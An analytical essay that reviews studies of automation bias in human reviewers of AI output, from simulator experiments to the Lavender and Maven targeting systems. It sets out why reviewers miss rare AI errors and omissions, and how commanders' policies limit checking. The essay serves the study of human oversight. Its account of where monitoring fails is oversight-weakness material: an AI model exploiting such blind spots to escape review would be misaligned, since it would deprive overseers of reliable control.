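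Errors of commission are more common than errors of omission in some experiments but not in others. Skitka's students were more likely to follow a bad instruction than to miss an unannounced event, but Foroughi's participants failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. A false alarm directs attention to where the contrary evidence is, which helps if the person has the time and inclination to look before acting. But when a summary leaves out an important message, as in the analyst's case, nothing on the page points to the error.

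Experimenters who only count button presses also can't determine why someone followed bad advice. Jovchevski and colleagues call it weak automation bias when people follow a system without consulting readily available contrary evidence, and strong automation bias when they know about the evidence and defer anyway. Making evidence easier to reach should help with the weak form, but it would help much less with a pilot who has already read the right gauge and decided to trust the checklist over it.

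### Can it be rational to stop checking?

In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to inferring complacency from missed failures. Aerossurance's *Complacency*, an article on whether the concept helps accident investigators, quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for what may be poor design.

Their argument starts from the fact that attention is limited. Looking at the engine gauges means looking away from the joystick and the fuel. A sensible operator therefore decides how often to check each source by how likely and how serious a problem there would be, and checks a source less often if it rarely goes wrong. Unless the operator watches a display continuously, even the best possible schedule will miss some failures that come and go between glances. To show complacency, an experimenter has to show that people looked less often than they should have,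 which a count of missed failures doesn't do.

If a gauge fault stays visible for ten seconds, as it did in the Toronto replication, someone who glances at the gauges once every 30 seconds will catch about a third of the faults. The constant groups caught about that share in 1993. If one glance every 30 seconds was the best anyone could do alongside the other two tasks, missing the remaining faults was not a mistake.

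Bagheri and Jamieson used their eye tracker to test this. The always-high group did go longer between looks at the gauges, and across participants, longer gaps went with fewer detected failures. However, the gaps in that group grew only over the first half hour and then shrank towards those of the other groups. If long, uneventful use made people neglect the gauges, the gaps should have kept growing. The four groups also gave similar ratings of trust, although with six people in each, the experiment could easily have missed a difference. The always-high group tended to have the least confidence in its own monitoring. Its members knew that the automation was imperfect and weren't told when they missed a fault, so they may have suspected that they were missing some.

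A follow-up paper, *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments*, tried to supply the missing standard by calculating the best rate of looking in this simulation. That rate was the same whatever the automation's reliability, which counts against the claim that the always-high group was right to look less. By the model's measure, the group's checking was less efficient, but it became more efficient over time, which doesn't fit complacency either. Bailey's participants, who waited much longer for a failure, instead got worse with experience. The best rate depends on the penalties the model assigns to looking and to missing a fault, which would differ in other tasks.

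Parasuraman and Manzey answered the objection in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, accepting that a missed failure is not enough to show complacency. Under their definition, operators are complacent only if they monitor an automated system less than some standard requires and their performance visibly suffers as a result. The standard can be a list of the readings a person would have to inspect to verify a recommendation, which an experimenter can compare with the readings the person opened. It need not be a mathematical optimum, which is hard to calculate for most real jobs.

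They also attribute the problem to attention rather than character. In their model, competing tasks draw attention away from the automated one, and this can happen without anyone deciding to neglect it. That would explain why the problem disappeared in 1993 when people had only the gauges to watch, and why it also affects experts. The model also allows for people who look straight at a display and fail to take in what it shows. Under a theory based on how often people look, these people would count as having checked.

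If people check automation less because their attention is better spent elsewhere, they should do better on their other tasks, but two of the experiments showed no such gain. In the Toronto replication, the always-high group was no better than the others at tracking or fuel management. In Skitka's experiment, students with the automated aid tracked their target no more accurately than those without it, and both groups reported the same effort and difficulty.

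This counts against the strongest version of the rational defence but doesn't refute it. With only two failures every ten minutes, raising the catch rate from 33 to 82 percent would have meant that a participant in the always-high group caught about one more failure in that time, and a participant might reasonably not care. The discussion in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, a 2024 study in which people classified vessels with an automated aid, also suggests that operators under heavy workload may stop tracking the automation's performance and rely on their earlier judgment of it. That could be a sensible way to save effort, but it would make a reviewer slow to notice if an update had made the system worse.

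### When someone needs the rare failure caught

A company or government that relies on human review gets the same catch rate whether its reviewers are biased or sensibly dividing their attention, but the remedies differ. Supervision might help if reviewers are neglecting checks that they have the time and reason to make. If they are already dividing their time as well as anyone could, telling them to be more vigilant means asking them to neglect something else.

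Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000 actions a day, one in 10,000 is harmful, and a proper check takes one minute. A reviewer who does nothing else for eight hours can check 480 actions. If nothing flags the harmful ones in advance, that reviewer will catch fewer than half of them, even if every check is perfect. The employer set this limit by assigning one person to the job, so the misses shouldn't be blamed on the reviewer's complacency. Jovchevski and colleagues similarly hold that errors caused by an unreasonable workload can fall outside automation bias.

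Reviewers may also have different stakes from the people they protect. Someone judged on how many cases they clear has good reason to check a reliable system lightly, while the public, who would be harmed if one bad action got through, might want every action checked. A level of checking that is rational for the reviewer can therefore be much too low for everyone else. This gap is likely to widen as failures become rarer, because the reviewer finds fewer of them per hour of checking.

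The 1993 experiment most obviously suggests relieving reviewers of competing tasks, but this may not be enough for AI oversight, because errors in many AI outputs are hard to recognise even when someone is looking at them, unlike an abnormal engine gauge. In *Automation bias and verification complexity*, Lyell and Coiera (2017) reviewed the literature and found automation bias in people who had only one task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify. A reviewer deciding whether a long intelligence summary is accurate, or whether a thousand lines of code are safe, is in much the same position.

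An experiment on electronic prescribing had similar results. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017), participants missed prescribing errors when the software gave no alert and acted on alerts that were clinically wrong. Neither interruptions nor greater task complexity affected these errors, contrary to what the researchers had expected. Correct alerts greatly reduced prescribing errors.

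The wider literature leaves some doubt about how large the problem is. Lyell and Coiera found that few studies had reported a statistical test of automation bias against a control condition. That comparison matters because people without automated advice make some of the same mistakes, as the engine-fire study found. Like the 1993 experiment, their review compares automation whose accuracy is constantly high with automation whose accuracy varies, so it can't settle whether reviewers who already have a good system would catch a smaller share of errors if they were given a better one.

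## Aircraft identification by West Point cadets and the public

In the 2024 CSET report, Lauren Kahn and colleagues recommended better training as one remedy for automation bias, but had little evidence that it works. Kahn has also run two survey experiments with Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, that bear more directly on whether training helps. One relates people's knowledge of AI to how readily they take its advice, and the other compares future Army officers with members of the public.

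In both experiments, participants look at a picture of an aircraft and say whether it belongs to their own country's military or an adversary's, judging by the taper of the wings, the shape of the wing tips and the shape of the tail. They start with five untimed practice rounds with immediate feedback. In the next ten rounds, they have 10 or 7 seconds to answer and can see only part of the aircraft. Five of these rounds are easier and show enough of all three features to identify the aircraft, but the five harder ones may hide a feature completely.

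After answering, participants usually receive a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers say either that this adviser has "undergone extensive testing and training" or that its testing and training are still going on. Participants can then keep or change their answer. In about one round in nine, they receive no advice and their first answer stands. The researchers made the advice right or wrong at random, regardless of how they described the adviser, so even the AI described as extensively tested was no more accurate than a coin toss.

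### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave this task to 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. They scored each person's background in AI from two quiz questions, exposure to the subject, and experience with programming and AI products. People with the lowest scores changed their answer after AI advice an estimated 20 percent of the time. The estimate rose to 25 percent for people further up the scale and fell to 16 percent for those at the top. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they know.

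The curve shows how often people changed their answers, whether or not the change was an improvement, so it measures reliance and doesn't directly measure error. It also includes few people at the upper end. Three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly.

A result in the appendix is more informative about whether knowledge improves judgment. Among people who had done badly during practice, only about half of the changes made by those with the least AI background corrected a wrong answer, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most.

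*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found no such clear benefit from experience with AI. Participants made a choice, saw an AI suggestion with an explanation, and could then switch. People without AI experience were misled most often by written explanations, switching to the wrong suggestion 73.3 percent of the time. People with experience were misled most often by bar charts, at 59.0 percent.

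### Cadets and the public

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) repeated the aircraft task in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with the 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Their main analysis covers the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could check the advice against the picture.

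| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Rounds in which the person switched to a wrong answer | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Adjusted estimate for rounds with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Average score in the practice rounds | 77% | 52% |

The two pairs of error percentages describe the same behaviour with different denominators. The 3.9 and 9.0 percent are shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. The AI was wrong about half the time, so counting only the rounds in which it was wrong roughly doubles the percentages. Kahn and colleagues do this in a regression that also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores, attitudes to AI, and AI background, and they get 8.3 percent for the cadets and 18.2 percent for the public.

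The choice of denominator matters more when the AI is usually right. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), another experiment on AI advice, the advice was right in 75 percent of trials. Participants overrode wrong advice in 9.7 percent of all trials, which was 39 percent of the trials in which the advice was wrong. If an AI system were wrong once in a hundred times, a reviewer who always followed it would commit an error of commission in only 1 percent of all cases.

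Neither pair gives the catch rate. Because there are only two possible answers, wrong advice agrees with any participant who starts out wrong. That participant has no reason to switch answers, so the study doesn't count the case as automation bias, even though the AI's error still gets through.

If people were as accurate in the main rounds as in practice, then out of 100 wrong recommendations to cadets, 23 would match a mistake the cadet had already made and about 8 would lead the cadet to give up a right answer. Cadets would catch the other 69 or so. For the public, the corresponding figures are 48 and 18, which leaves 34 caught. The main rounds were harder than practice, so both catch rates were probably lower than this. But on these figures, most of the cadets' advantage comes from being better at recognising aircraft, and less than a third from resisting bad advice.

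The public scored 52 percent in practice on a two-way choice, which is close to guessing, so it made sense for them to take advice from a system they had been told was well tested. Some of what the study counts as automation bias may be reasonable deference by people who couldn't interpret the contrary evidence.

### Rejecting correct advice

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds and the public in 45.1 percent. They conclude that algorithm aversion was much more common than automation bias in both groups, and that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more willing to accept good advice.

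The counts don't support this. About half of the cadets' 516 rounds, or 258, should have had correct advice, and the study counts 229 of these, or 89 percent, as rejections. If all 229 were real rejections, the cadets must have started with the wrong answer at least 89 percent of the time, yet in practice they had been wrong only 23 percent of the time. The 229 must include many rounds in which cadets were right to begin with and kept their answer. A group that never changed an answer would score about 50 percent by this measure, so two groups that seldom changed theirs were bound to get similar figures.

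Kahn and colleagues acknowledge part of the problem, that people may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the AI. Comparing AI advice with human advice is a better test of aversion to the machine itself. This comparison shows little sign of aversion, since both groups changed their answers slightly more often for the AI than for the human analyst, though neither difference was statistically significant.

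*Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* measures missed corrections more cleanly, because it isolates the cases in which a person's first choice was wrong and the AI was right. In those cases, people with AI experience switched 47.1 percent of the time and people without it 51.0 percent, so both groups missed about half of the corrections. The study had no human adviser for comparison, so this could be ordinary stubbornness rather than a response to AI in particular.

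The evidence of algorithm aversion is stronger among soldiers deciding on strikes. Schneier (2026), in *AI for Military Support*, reproduces the abstract of *Black Box Warfare*, which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel and a replica of a real targeting system. The personnel showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike risked high collateral damage, and explanations of the recommendations reduced this aversion. Approving a strike differs from labelling a silhouette, and people may want a human involved for moral reasons even if the machine is accurate. Still, the result is a reason not to treat the cadets as typical of military users.

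### Did training protect the cadets?

Defense One (2026) reported that West Point's efforts to teach cadets about AI "seemed to work". Kahn and colleagues think education and exposure to AI probably helped, but say they cannot prove it.

The study did not include untrained cadets or test the cadets before their training. West Point also selects its students, and of the 529 invited, 236 volunteered for a small amount of course credit. They were 72 percent male, compared with 43 percent of the public sample, and more of them had studied science or engineering. They all attended one American academy, while the public sample came from nine countries.

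The public also took the survey in 2022, three years before the cadets. By 2025, chatbots such as ChatGPT were in wide use and their mistakes were well known. Kahn and colleagues argue that the aircraft task hadn't changed and that the average person still knows little about AI. But cadets who have caught a chatbot inventing a reference may be warier of AI advice because of that experience rather than their Army training, and a public sample from 2025 might have been warier too.

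If knowledge of AI protected the cadets, people who knew more about AI should have followed wrong advice less often. The regression found no significant relationship between the two, but it covered only 870 rounds and could have missed a modest one. The curve from the earlier survey doesn't clearly predict the cadets' result either. Reliance on the fitted curve peaks at a background score of about 0.42, and the cadets averaged 0.41 on a slightly reweighted version of the same scale, which would put them close to the peak.

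Cadets may simply be more reluctant to change their minds. They switched less often than the public after every kind of advice, including a human analyst's. The advice in this experiment was worthless on average, so anyone who could do the task at all would have done best to ignore it, and stubbornness would look the same as good judgment. Testing reviewers with an AI that was right 95 percent of the time would distinguish the two, because a stubborn reviewer would reject many good corrections. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* shows how easily people can become more willing to accept advice without getting better at judging it. With one of its interface designs, people followed 67.8 percent of correct advice and overrode 43.8 percent of wrong advice; with another, they followed 77.4 percent and overrode 35.4 percent.

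The cadets switched their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as well tested as when it was described as still in testing, which is one sign that they were doing more than sticking to their first answers. The public sample switched about equally often in both cases. Paying attention to a system's test record is a good habit, but here the record was only a sentence on a screen, unrelated to how often the advice was right. The experiment couldn't show how cadets would respond to a system whose reliability they had learned by using it.

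The design also made good review easier than it often is, because participants had to commit to an answer before they saw the advice. Someone reviewing an AI summary usually reads the summary first. The design couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants had no chance to reconsider in rounds without advice. The cadets' result therefore doesn't show whether they would notice a threat that the system had failed to report.

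### Courses, expertise and practice with failures

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded in 2010 that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* supports a version of that claim for courses about AI. The trial tested 44 doctors in Pakistan in 2025 who had all completed a 20-hour course that included training in critically evaluating a language model's output. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

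Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9 percent on average, and those given the planted errors scored 73.3 percent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. That difference is averaged over all six cases, so if the sound recommendations helped both groups equally, the loss on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. Only about 70 percent of the doctors consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the errors may have lowered scores more among those who read them. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may have prevented a larger loss, but it clearly didn't make the doctors immune to the errors.

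Expertise in the task itself gives some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of what they believed was an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the system's suggestion was right, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell less, from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

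The most encouraging results come from letting trainees see the automation fail. For *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey trained 24 engineering students to run a simulated spacecraft life-support system with an aid that raised alarms and diagnosed faults. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. Half also saw it miss two of the ten faults during training.

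In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then missed one. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80 percent failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those who had seen the aid fail in special training. After experiencing this one failure, the warned students did about as well as the others. When the aid missed another fault a little later, 22 percent of the warned students failed to notice in time, compared with 18 percent of those with the special training.

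The aid then gave a false diagnosis, and 74 percent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Seeing missed alarms had made students more alert to missed alarms, but no more sceptical of the aid's diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that found the opposite. Students who had seen false diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but did not look any harder for faults when the aid raised no alarm. Training that covers only an AI system's false alarms may therefore do little to help an analyst notice that a summary has left out the important message.

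Seeing an aid fail can make people less likely to follow its false diagnoses. In *Misuse of automation*, Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a similar simulation in 2010. Nine of the 44 who had never seen the aid fail followed a false diagnosis at the end of the session, compared with two of the 44 who had seen one false diagnosis at the start. Whether the aid had given 5 or 20 correct diagnoses beforehand made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the idea that each further success makes people more careless, although the groups were small.

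Of the 11 students who followed the false diagnosis, five had already opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong, so a checklist of readings to open wouldn't have helped them. Four of those five seemed not to have taken in what they were looking at.

Dietrich Manzey co-wrote the 2010 review and the reports of both experiments, and their findings are compatible if "prevent" means "eliminate". Warnings alone left most students unprepared for the first missed alarm, while practice with failures greatly reduced, but did not eliminate, the kind of error the students had practised avoiding. Kahn and colleagues describe West Point's teaching on AI only in broad terms, so it isn't clear how much practice of this sort the cadets had.

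It is also unclear how long the benefit lasts. In the 2010 experiment, students who had seen an early failure checked an average of 97 percent of the relevant readings over a two-hour session, against 92 percent for the others, and the gap did not change significantly. But the first group's trust in the aid had begun to recover within about the first hour, and the students were not followed after the session.

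## Machine summaries and target lists in intelligence work

Practice with failures helps people when they find out that something went wrong. The warned engineering students became more alert after they experienced a missed alarm. An intelligence analyst who approves a summary that leaves out the most important message may never learn of the mistake.

### What a summary leaves out

An analyst can check an alert, or a claim with a citation, by looking at what it points to, but the only sure way to find an omission is to go back to the sources.

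Suppose the summary of 400 intercepted messages in the opening example cites 12 of them. At a minute each, the analyst can read those in 12 minutes. Looking for omissions means reading the other 388, which takes about six and a half hours and is the work the summary was supposed to save.

Spot checks can expose a summariser that often omits important messages, but they are unlikely to catch a rare omission. An analyst who reads 20 of the 388 messages at random will, on average, catch about 5 percent of the important ones that the summary left out. The chance of finding at least one is 41 percent if ten are missing, but only 5 percent if one is missing.

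A keyword search is quick, but it finds only what the analyst thinks to look for. According to a Washington Post investigation carried by the NZ Herald, Hamas operatives often used the Arabic word for watermelon as code for a bomb, and software at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, could not tell those conversations from ones about fruit. A summary that left out the coded conversations as small talk would still look complete to an analyst.

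Narrow instructions can also cause omissions. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (Shin, 2026) tested this with 64 written radiology cases, each of which paired a lung nodule with a more urgent finding, such as a collapsed lung under pressure. When asked for all significant findings, the four language models tested mentioned the urgent finding almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, GPT-4o mentioned the urgent finding in 8 percent of cases and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 53 percent, with the other two models in between.

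The effect was weaker in driving scenarios, where the hazards were more obvious. It also varied widely between models. Larger models were not consistently better, but one flagship model kept reporting dangerous findings despite its narrow task. These models are well behind the best now available, so the percentages may not describe current systems.

Shin answers the possible objection that the models were only following instructions by arguing that people who overlook things while concentrating on a task are following instructions too. The omission affects the analyst the same way whether or not the model was following instructions. An analyst who asks for a summary of activity on the northern border may get an accurate one that leaves out an order to move fuel to an airfield in the south. A test that scored the summariser only on the northern border would not count this kind of omission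 in its error rate.

In a smaller test with 24 scenarios, Shin added a second AI process with open-ended instructions, and it restored every omitted finding. This approach could suit intelligence work, because software can easily reread 388 messages. But Shin's cases were short, and each contained one known danger. A second model working through hundreds of real messages would have to pick out the ones that matter, and if it flagged too many, the analyst would again have to read most of them.

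A language model may also influence an analysis before there is any output to review. If it suggests the hypotheses, an analyst may test each one carefully and never think of one it left out. Junior analysts who consult a model instead of a senior colleague might get less practice at weighing evidence. These are plausible arguments rather than measured effects.

### An experiment with trainee analysts

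The experiment closest to analysts' daily work comes from Germany. In *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025) gave 50 news articles, many about the 2017 poison gas attack at Khan Shaykhun in Syria, to 29 soldiers on a master's course in intelligence. The soldiers had 25 minutes to answer a commander's questions, citing sources, and five more to judge how likely various claims were. Fourteen had an AI tool that answered questions, summarised each article and highlighted names and places. The other 15 had an ordinary keyword search. Seven experienced analysts supplied the reference answers without AI or a time limit, taking nearly four hours on average.

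The AI group scored higher on every question but one, and its likelihood estimates were closer to the experts'. The clearest gains were on questions with short factual answers. The groups did not differ significantly on questions that required longer arguments from ambiguous evidence. The AI group was no more confident in its judgments than the other group, so the confidence ratings show no sign that the tool made people overconfident.

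Two of the 21 questions were traps, since the correct answer to each was "none." One asked which other nations had taken part in the American air strike that followed the attack, and the other asked for signs of a conventional explosion without a release of gas. The AI search got both wrong because it always found some passage that looked like an answer.

Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many participants repeated these wrong answers, so the experiment does not show how often participants caught them. But the AI group scored higher on every question except one, so it must have done better than the group without AI on at least one of the questions where the AI search gave a wrong answer. This is only weak evidence that trainees can reject a wrong answer, because the groups were small and the soldiers without AI got through less of the material.

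The soldiers' opinions of the tool suggest a different problem, which is that some errors are harder to notice than others. Three soldiers gave up on the highlighting after noticing errors such as people labelled as places, while the summaries got the highest suitability rating, 4.2 out of 5. These ratings may partly reflect how visible each feature's errors were, because a reader can see a wrong label but not a sentence that a summary left out.

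The summaries shortened articles mainly by deleting parts of sentences, because versions that rephrased the text had added facts from the model's training data. Deleting text makes invented content less likely, but it also removes half to two-thirds of each article, and the experiment did not separately test whether anything important was lost.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known claims about analysts deferring to AI concern Lavender, a system the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza to score how likely people were to belong to a militant group. People familiar with the system told the Washington Post that a person's score could rise if they often changed phone numbers or were in a WhatsApp group with a known militant.

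An April 2024 investigation by the news site +972 Magazine, excerpted by Longreads (2024), alleged that early in the war the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt Lavender's lists without requiring them to examine the raw intelligence. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each name, just to make sure the target was male, although the system was known to be wrong in about 10 percent of cases. The magazine's follow-up article, *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare*, cites six Israeli intelligence officers who said Lavender had generated tens of thousands of targets.

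The military rejected these claims in a statement published by The Guardian as *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives. It added that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. In a later statement to the Associated Press, carried by Fortune (2025), the military said that its analysts do use AI-enabled systems to help identify targets, and that this produces more targets faster without losing accuracy. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence think tank, interprets the evidence as showing that speed mattered more than accuracy.

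Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) considers the two accounts at least partly consistent. The military was describing its rules, while the officers were describing what they did, which may not have followed those rules.

The Washington Post's investigation, from later in 2024, supports parts of both accounts. About 300 soldiers staffed the targeting centre around the clock, and vetting a recommendation took from three minutes to five hours. However, two people said that at the start of the war the military cut the human intelligence needed to confirm a Lavender prediction from two pieces to one. A soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating the prediction. Another person said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was male.

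Kahn and colleagues cite this investigation in judging that the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably incorrect. It is evidence against 20 seconds as the usual review time, but it supports the more serious part of the allegation, that officers approved some names without any independent check. Almost all the witnesses on both sides are anonymous, and none says what share of Lavender's errors officers caught.

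### When a commander accepts the error rate

An officer shows individual deference by accepting a name too readily despite having the time, evidence and duty to check it. Command policy determines whether the officer has any of these.

The decision to approve Lavender seems to have been a matter of policy. According to sources in a Guardian report relayed by Ynet, the military approved its extensive use after an intelligence unit checked a random sample of its predictions and found that 90 percent were accurate. At that rate, a list of 1,000 names would include about 100 errors. If nearly all the people wrongly listed were men, checking only that each target was male would catch almost none of these errors. Close to 10 percent of the names would still be wrong, regardless of what the officers thought of the software.

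An officer who distrusted Lavender would have got much the same result as one who trusted it if both had 20 seconds per name and orders to move on. One person can clear 1,000 names in about five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, 50 hours at three minutes each, or 5,000 hours at five hours each. A commander who sets the number of targets and staff therefore also limits how many errors those staff can catch. One intelligence officer in the Ynet account described constant pressure to supply more targets. Yossi Sariel, who commanded Unit 8200, had argued in a book that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in wartime.

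A commander who knowingly accepts a 10 percent error rate in a target list isn't necessarily showing automation bias. The objection is that the commander gives too little weight to the people wrongly listed, and teaching officers about automation bias would not change that.

Commanders can also misjudge how accurate a list is. Lowering the score needed to put someone on a list adds names and usually raises the share of errors, so a figure of 90 percent accuracy applies only to the cut-off at which the unit measured it. According to the Washington Post, reports to senior Israeli commanders did not show whether a finding came from an analyst or an algorithm. Commanders who didn't know a finding came from software had no reason to check it differently.

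The Post also describes a program that estimated how many people remained in a building by counting the phones connected to a nearby cell tower. It showed green if occupancy was 25 percent or less, which was low enough to pass the building to a commander for a decision. The estimate did not account for phones that were switched off or children without phones, and a commander who saw only the colour would have had no indication of this.

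Staffing decisions can also lower the share of errors that people catch. An internal audit found that some of the military's Arabic-language tools misunderstood important slang. Meanwhile, Unit 8200 had been cutting Arabic specialists, the people most likely to notice such errors. The US Army had made a similar staffing mistake with its Patriot crews.

Israeli experiments found algorithm aversion and no automation bias, which suggests that soldiers' own inclinations may not explain the reports about Lavender. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross co-wrote and the Journal of Conflict Resolution published, reports the experiments, and Shereshevsky (2026) describes them in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*. Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from a decision-support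 system. The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

*The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, from the University of Haifa, reports an experimental survey with simulated decisions and no quota for participants to meet. Differences in approval also don't show how well people distinguish right recommendations from wrong ones, so providing more detail isn't an improvement just because it closes the gap in approval. Still, if soldiers are wary of AI in a survey but approve its targets in seconds during a war, their orders may explain the quick approvals better than their trust in machines does.

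Shereshevsky considers scale a deeper risk than automation bias, because an army that can find more lawful targets may attack more of them. Scale also multiplies mistakes. Aviv Kohavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the military's new system generated 100 a day. If 1 percent of targets were wrong after review, the old pace would produce one mistake every two years and the new pace one every day. The number of wrong targets could rise more than 700-fold even if reviewers caught the same share of errors.

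### Maven and the Minab school strike

The US military's Maven Smart System uses computer vision and other machine learning to help identify targets. Kahn and colleagues report that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven with 20 people, performed about as well as a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. In the 2026 war with Iran, Maven reportedly gave senior commanders in minutes information that used to take hours or days, and it helped American forces attack thousands of targets in a short period.

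These figures measure speed and staffing, not how long anyone spent checking a target or how many recommendations people rejected. A team a hundredth of the size also has fewer people who might know that a building's database entry is out of date.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school and its grounds in Minab, in southern Iran. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that a UN mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe that the American strike was a war crime. It also cites Bloomberg's finding that Maven had recommended the school site as a target.

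The official inquiry could show how people checked that recommendation, but the Pentagon had not published it by late October. The inquiry began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which relays a CNN report. Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

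Bloomberg's account cites officials involved in the unreleased review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) lists the contributing causes Bloomberg reported: flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since AI was one cause among several.

"Over-reliance on AI" could describe different failures. If a reviewer approved the target without opening a recent photograph that clearly showed a school, that would be automation bias. But if Maven and the reviewers were all using the same outdated imagery, a careful reviewer could have checked the recommendation against the imagery and found that they matched. Staffing cuts might also have left nobody with time to look for a newer picture. The public evidence doesn't yet show which of these happened.

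David Petraeus, a retired US Army general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision in the Minab case. That may be true, but it does not show that the person could have caught the error. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply placing a human in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. It would be more useful to know what evidence the person in the Minab case saw and how long they had to consider it.

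US Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). A second system could help if it compared each target with newer images or a separate record of where schools are. If it used the same outdated data as the first, it would probably repeat the mistake, and a reviewer who saw two systems agree might check the target less closely.

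### How much of the evidence comes from analysts

The claim that analysts rely too much on machine summaries is mostly an inference from studies of other people. Nitzl and colleagues tested trainees and did not count how many AI errors the trainees caught. In the Israeli survey, military personnel answered questions about strikes, and in the West Point experiment, cadets had to recognise aircraft. The Australian Army Research Centre describes simulations of decisions about lethal force, which suggested that people don't always give weight to a decision-support system's output. None of these studies measured how often working analysts notice that a summary has left something out.

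People who took part in the targeting in Gaza have given more direct support for the claim that commanders can reduce human checking to almost nothing, though their evidence is testimony rather than measurements.

Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that there is little behavioural research on automation bias in military settings. They rely on Lyell and Coiera's review to argue that more accurate systems make the bias more likely, but the review compares constant with varying accuracy, so it can't settle that question.

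The doctors in Pakistan who read flawed recommendations from GPT-4o had a task closer to an analyst's job than the simulator participants did, because they had to weigh a written assessment against the facts of a case. The simulator participants missed failures even with accurate gauges on the screen. An analyst may have only a folder of unread messages, which suggests that analysts would miss more. Analysts also have less chance to learn how reliable a system is, because they may wait years to find out whether a judgment was right, if they ever do. But NATO procedures call for analysts to state how confident they are in their assessments, and that habit might make them more careful than a student watching gauges.

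Researchers could test whether analysts catch omissions in machine summaries by giving working analysts a set of reports and a summary that leaves out one important item, then counting how many find it. Varying how many good summaries the analysts had seen beforehand would show whether they check less after a run of them. The test would also need a group that read the reports without a summary, because analysts miss important items on their own too.

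## Keeping reviewers attentive when errors are rare: pay and planted errors

People who check a reliable system less often may be dividing their attention sensibly, as the flight-simulator studies suggested. An employer who needs rare errors caught has to give them a reason to keep checking. The obvious way is to pay them for correct work, but this gets more expensive as the system improves.

### The contracting paradox

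Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, professors at the Wharton School, named this problem the human-AI contracting paradox in 2025. They found that the pay needed for consistent oversight rises sharply as errors become rarer, according to a summary from the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative. A rational manager might then delay adopting a better system, run it without review and accept occasional failures, or choose a less reliable system because it keeps people more engaged.

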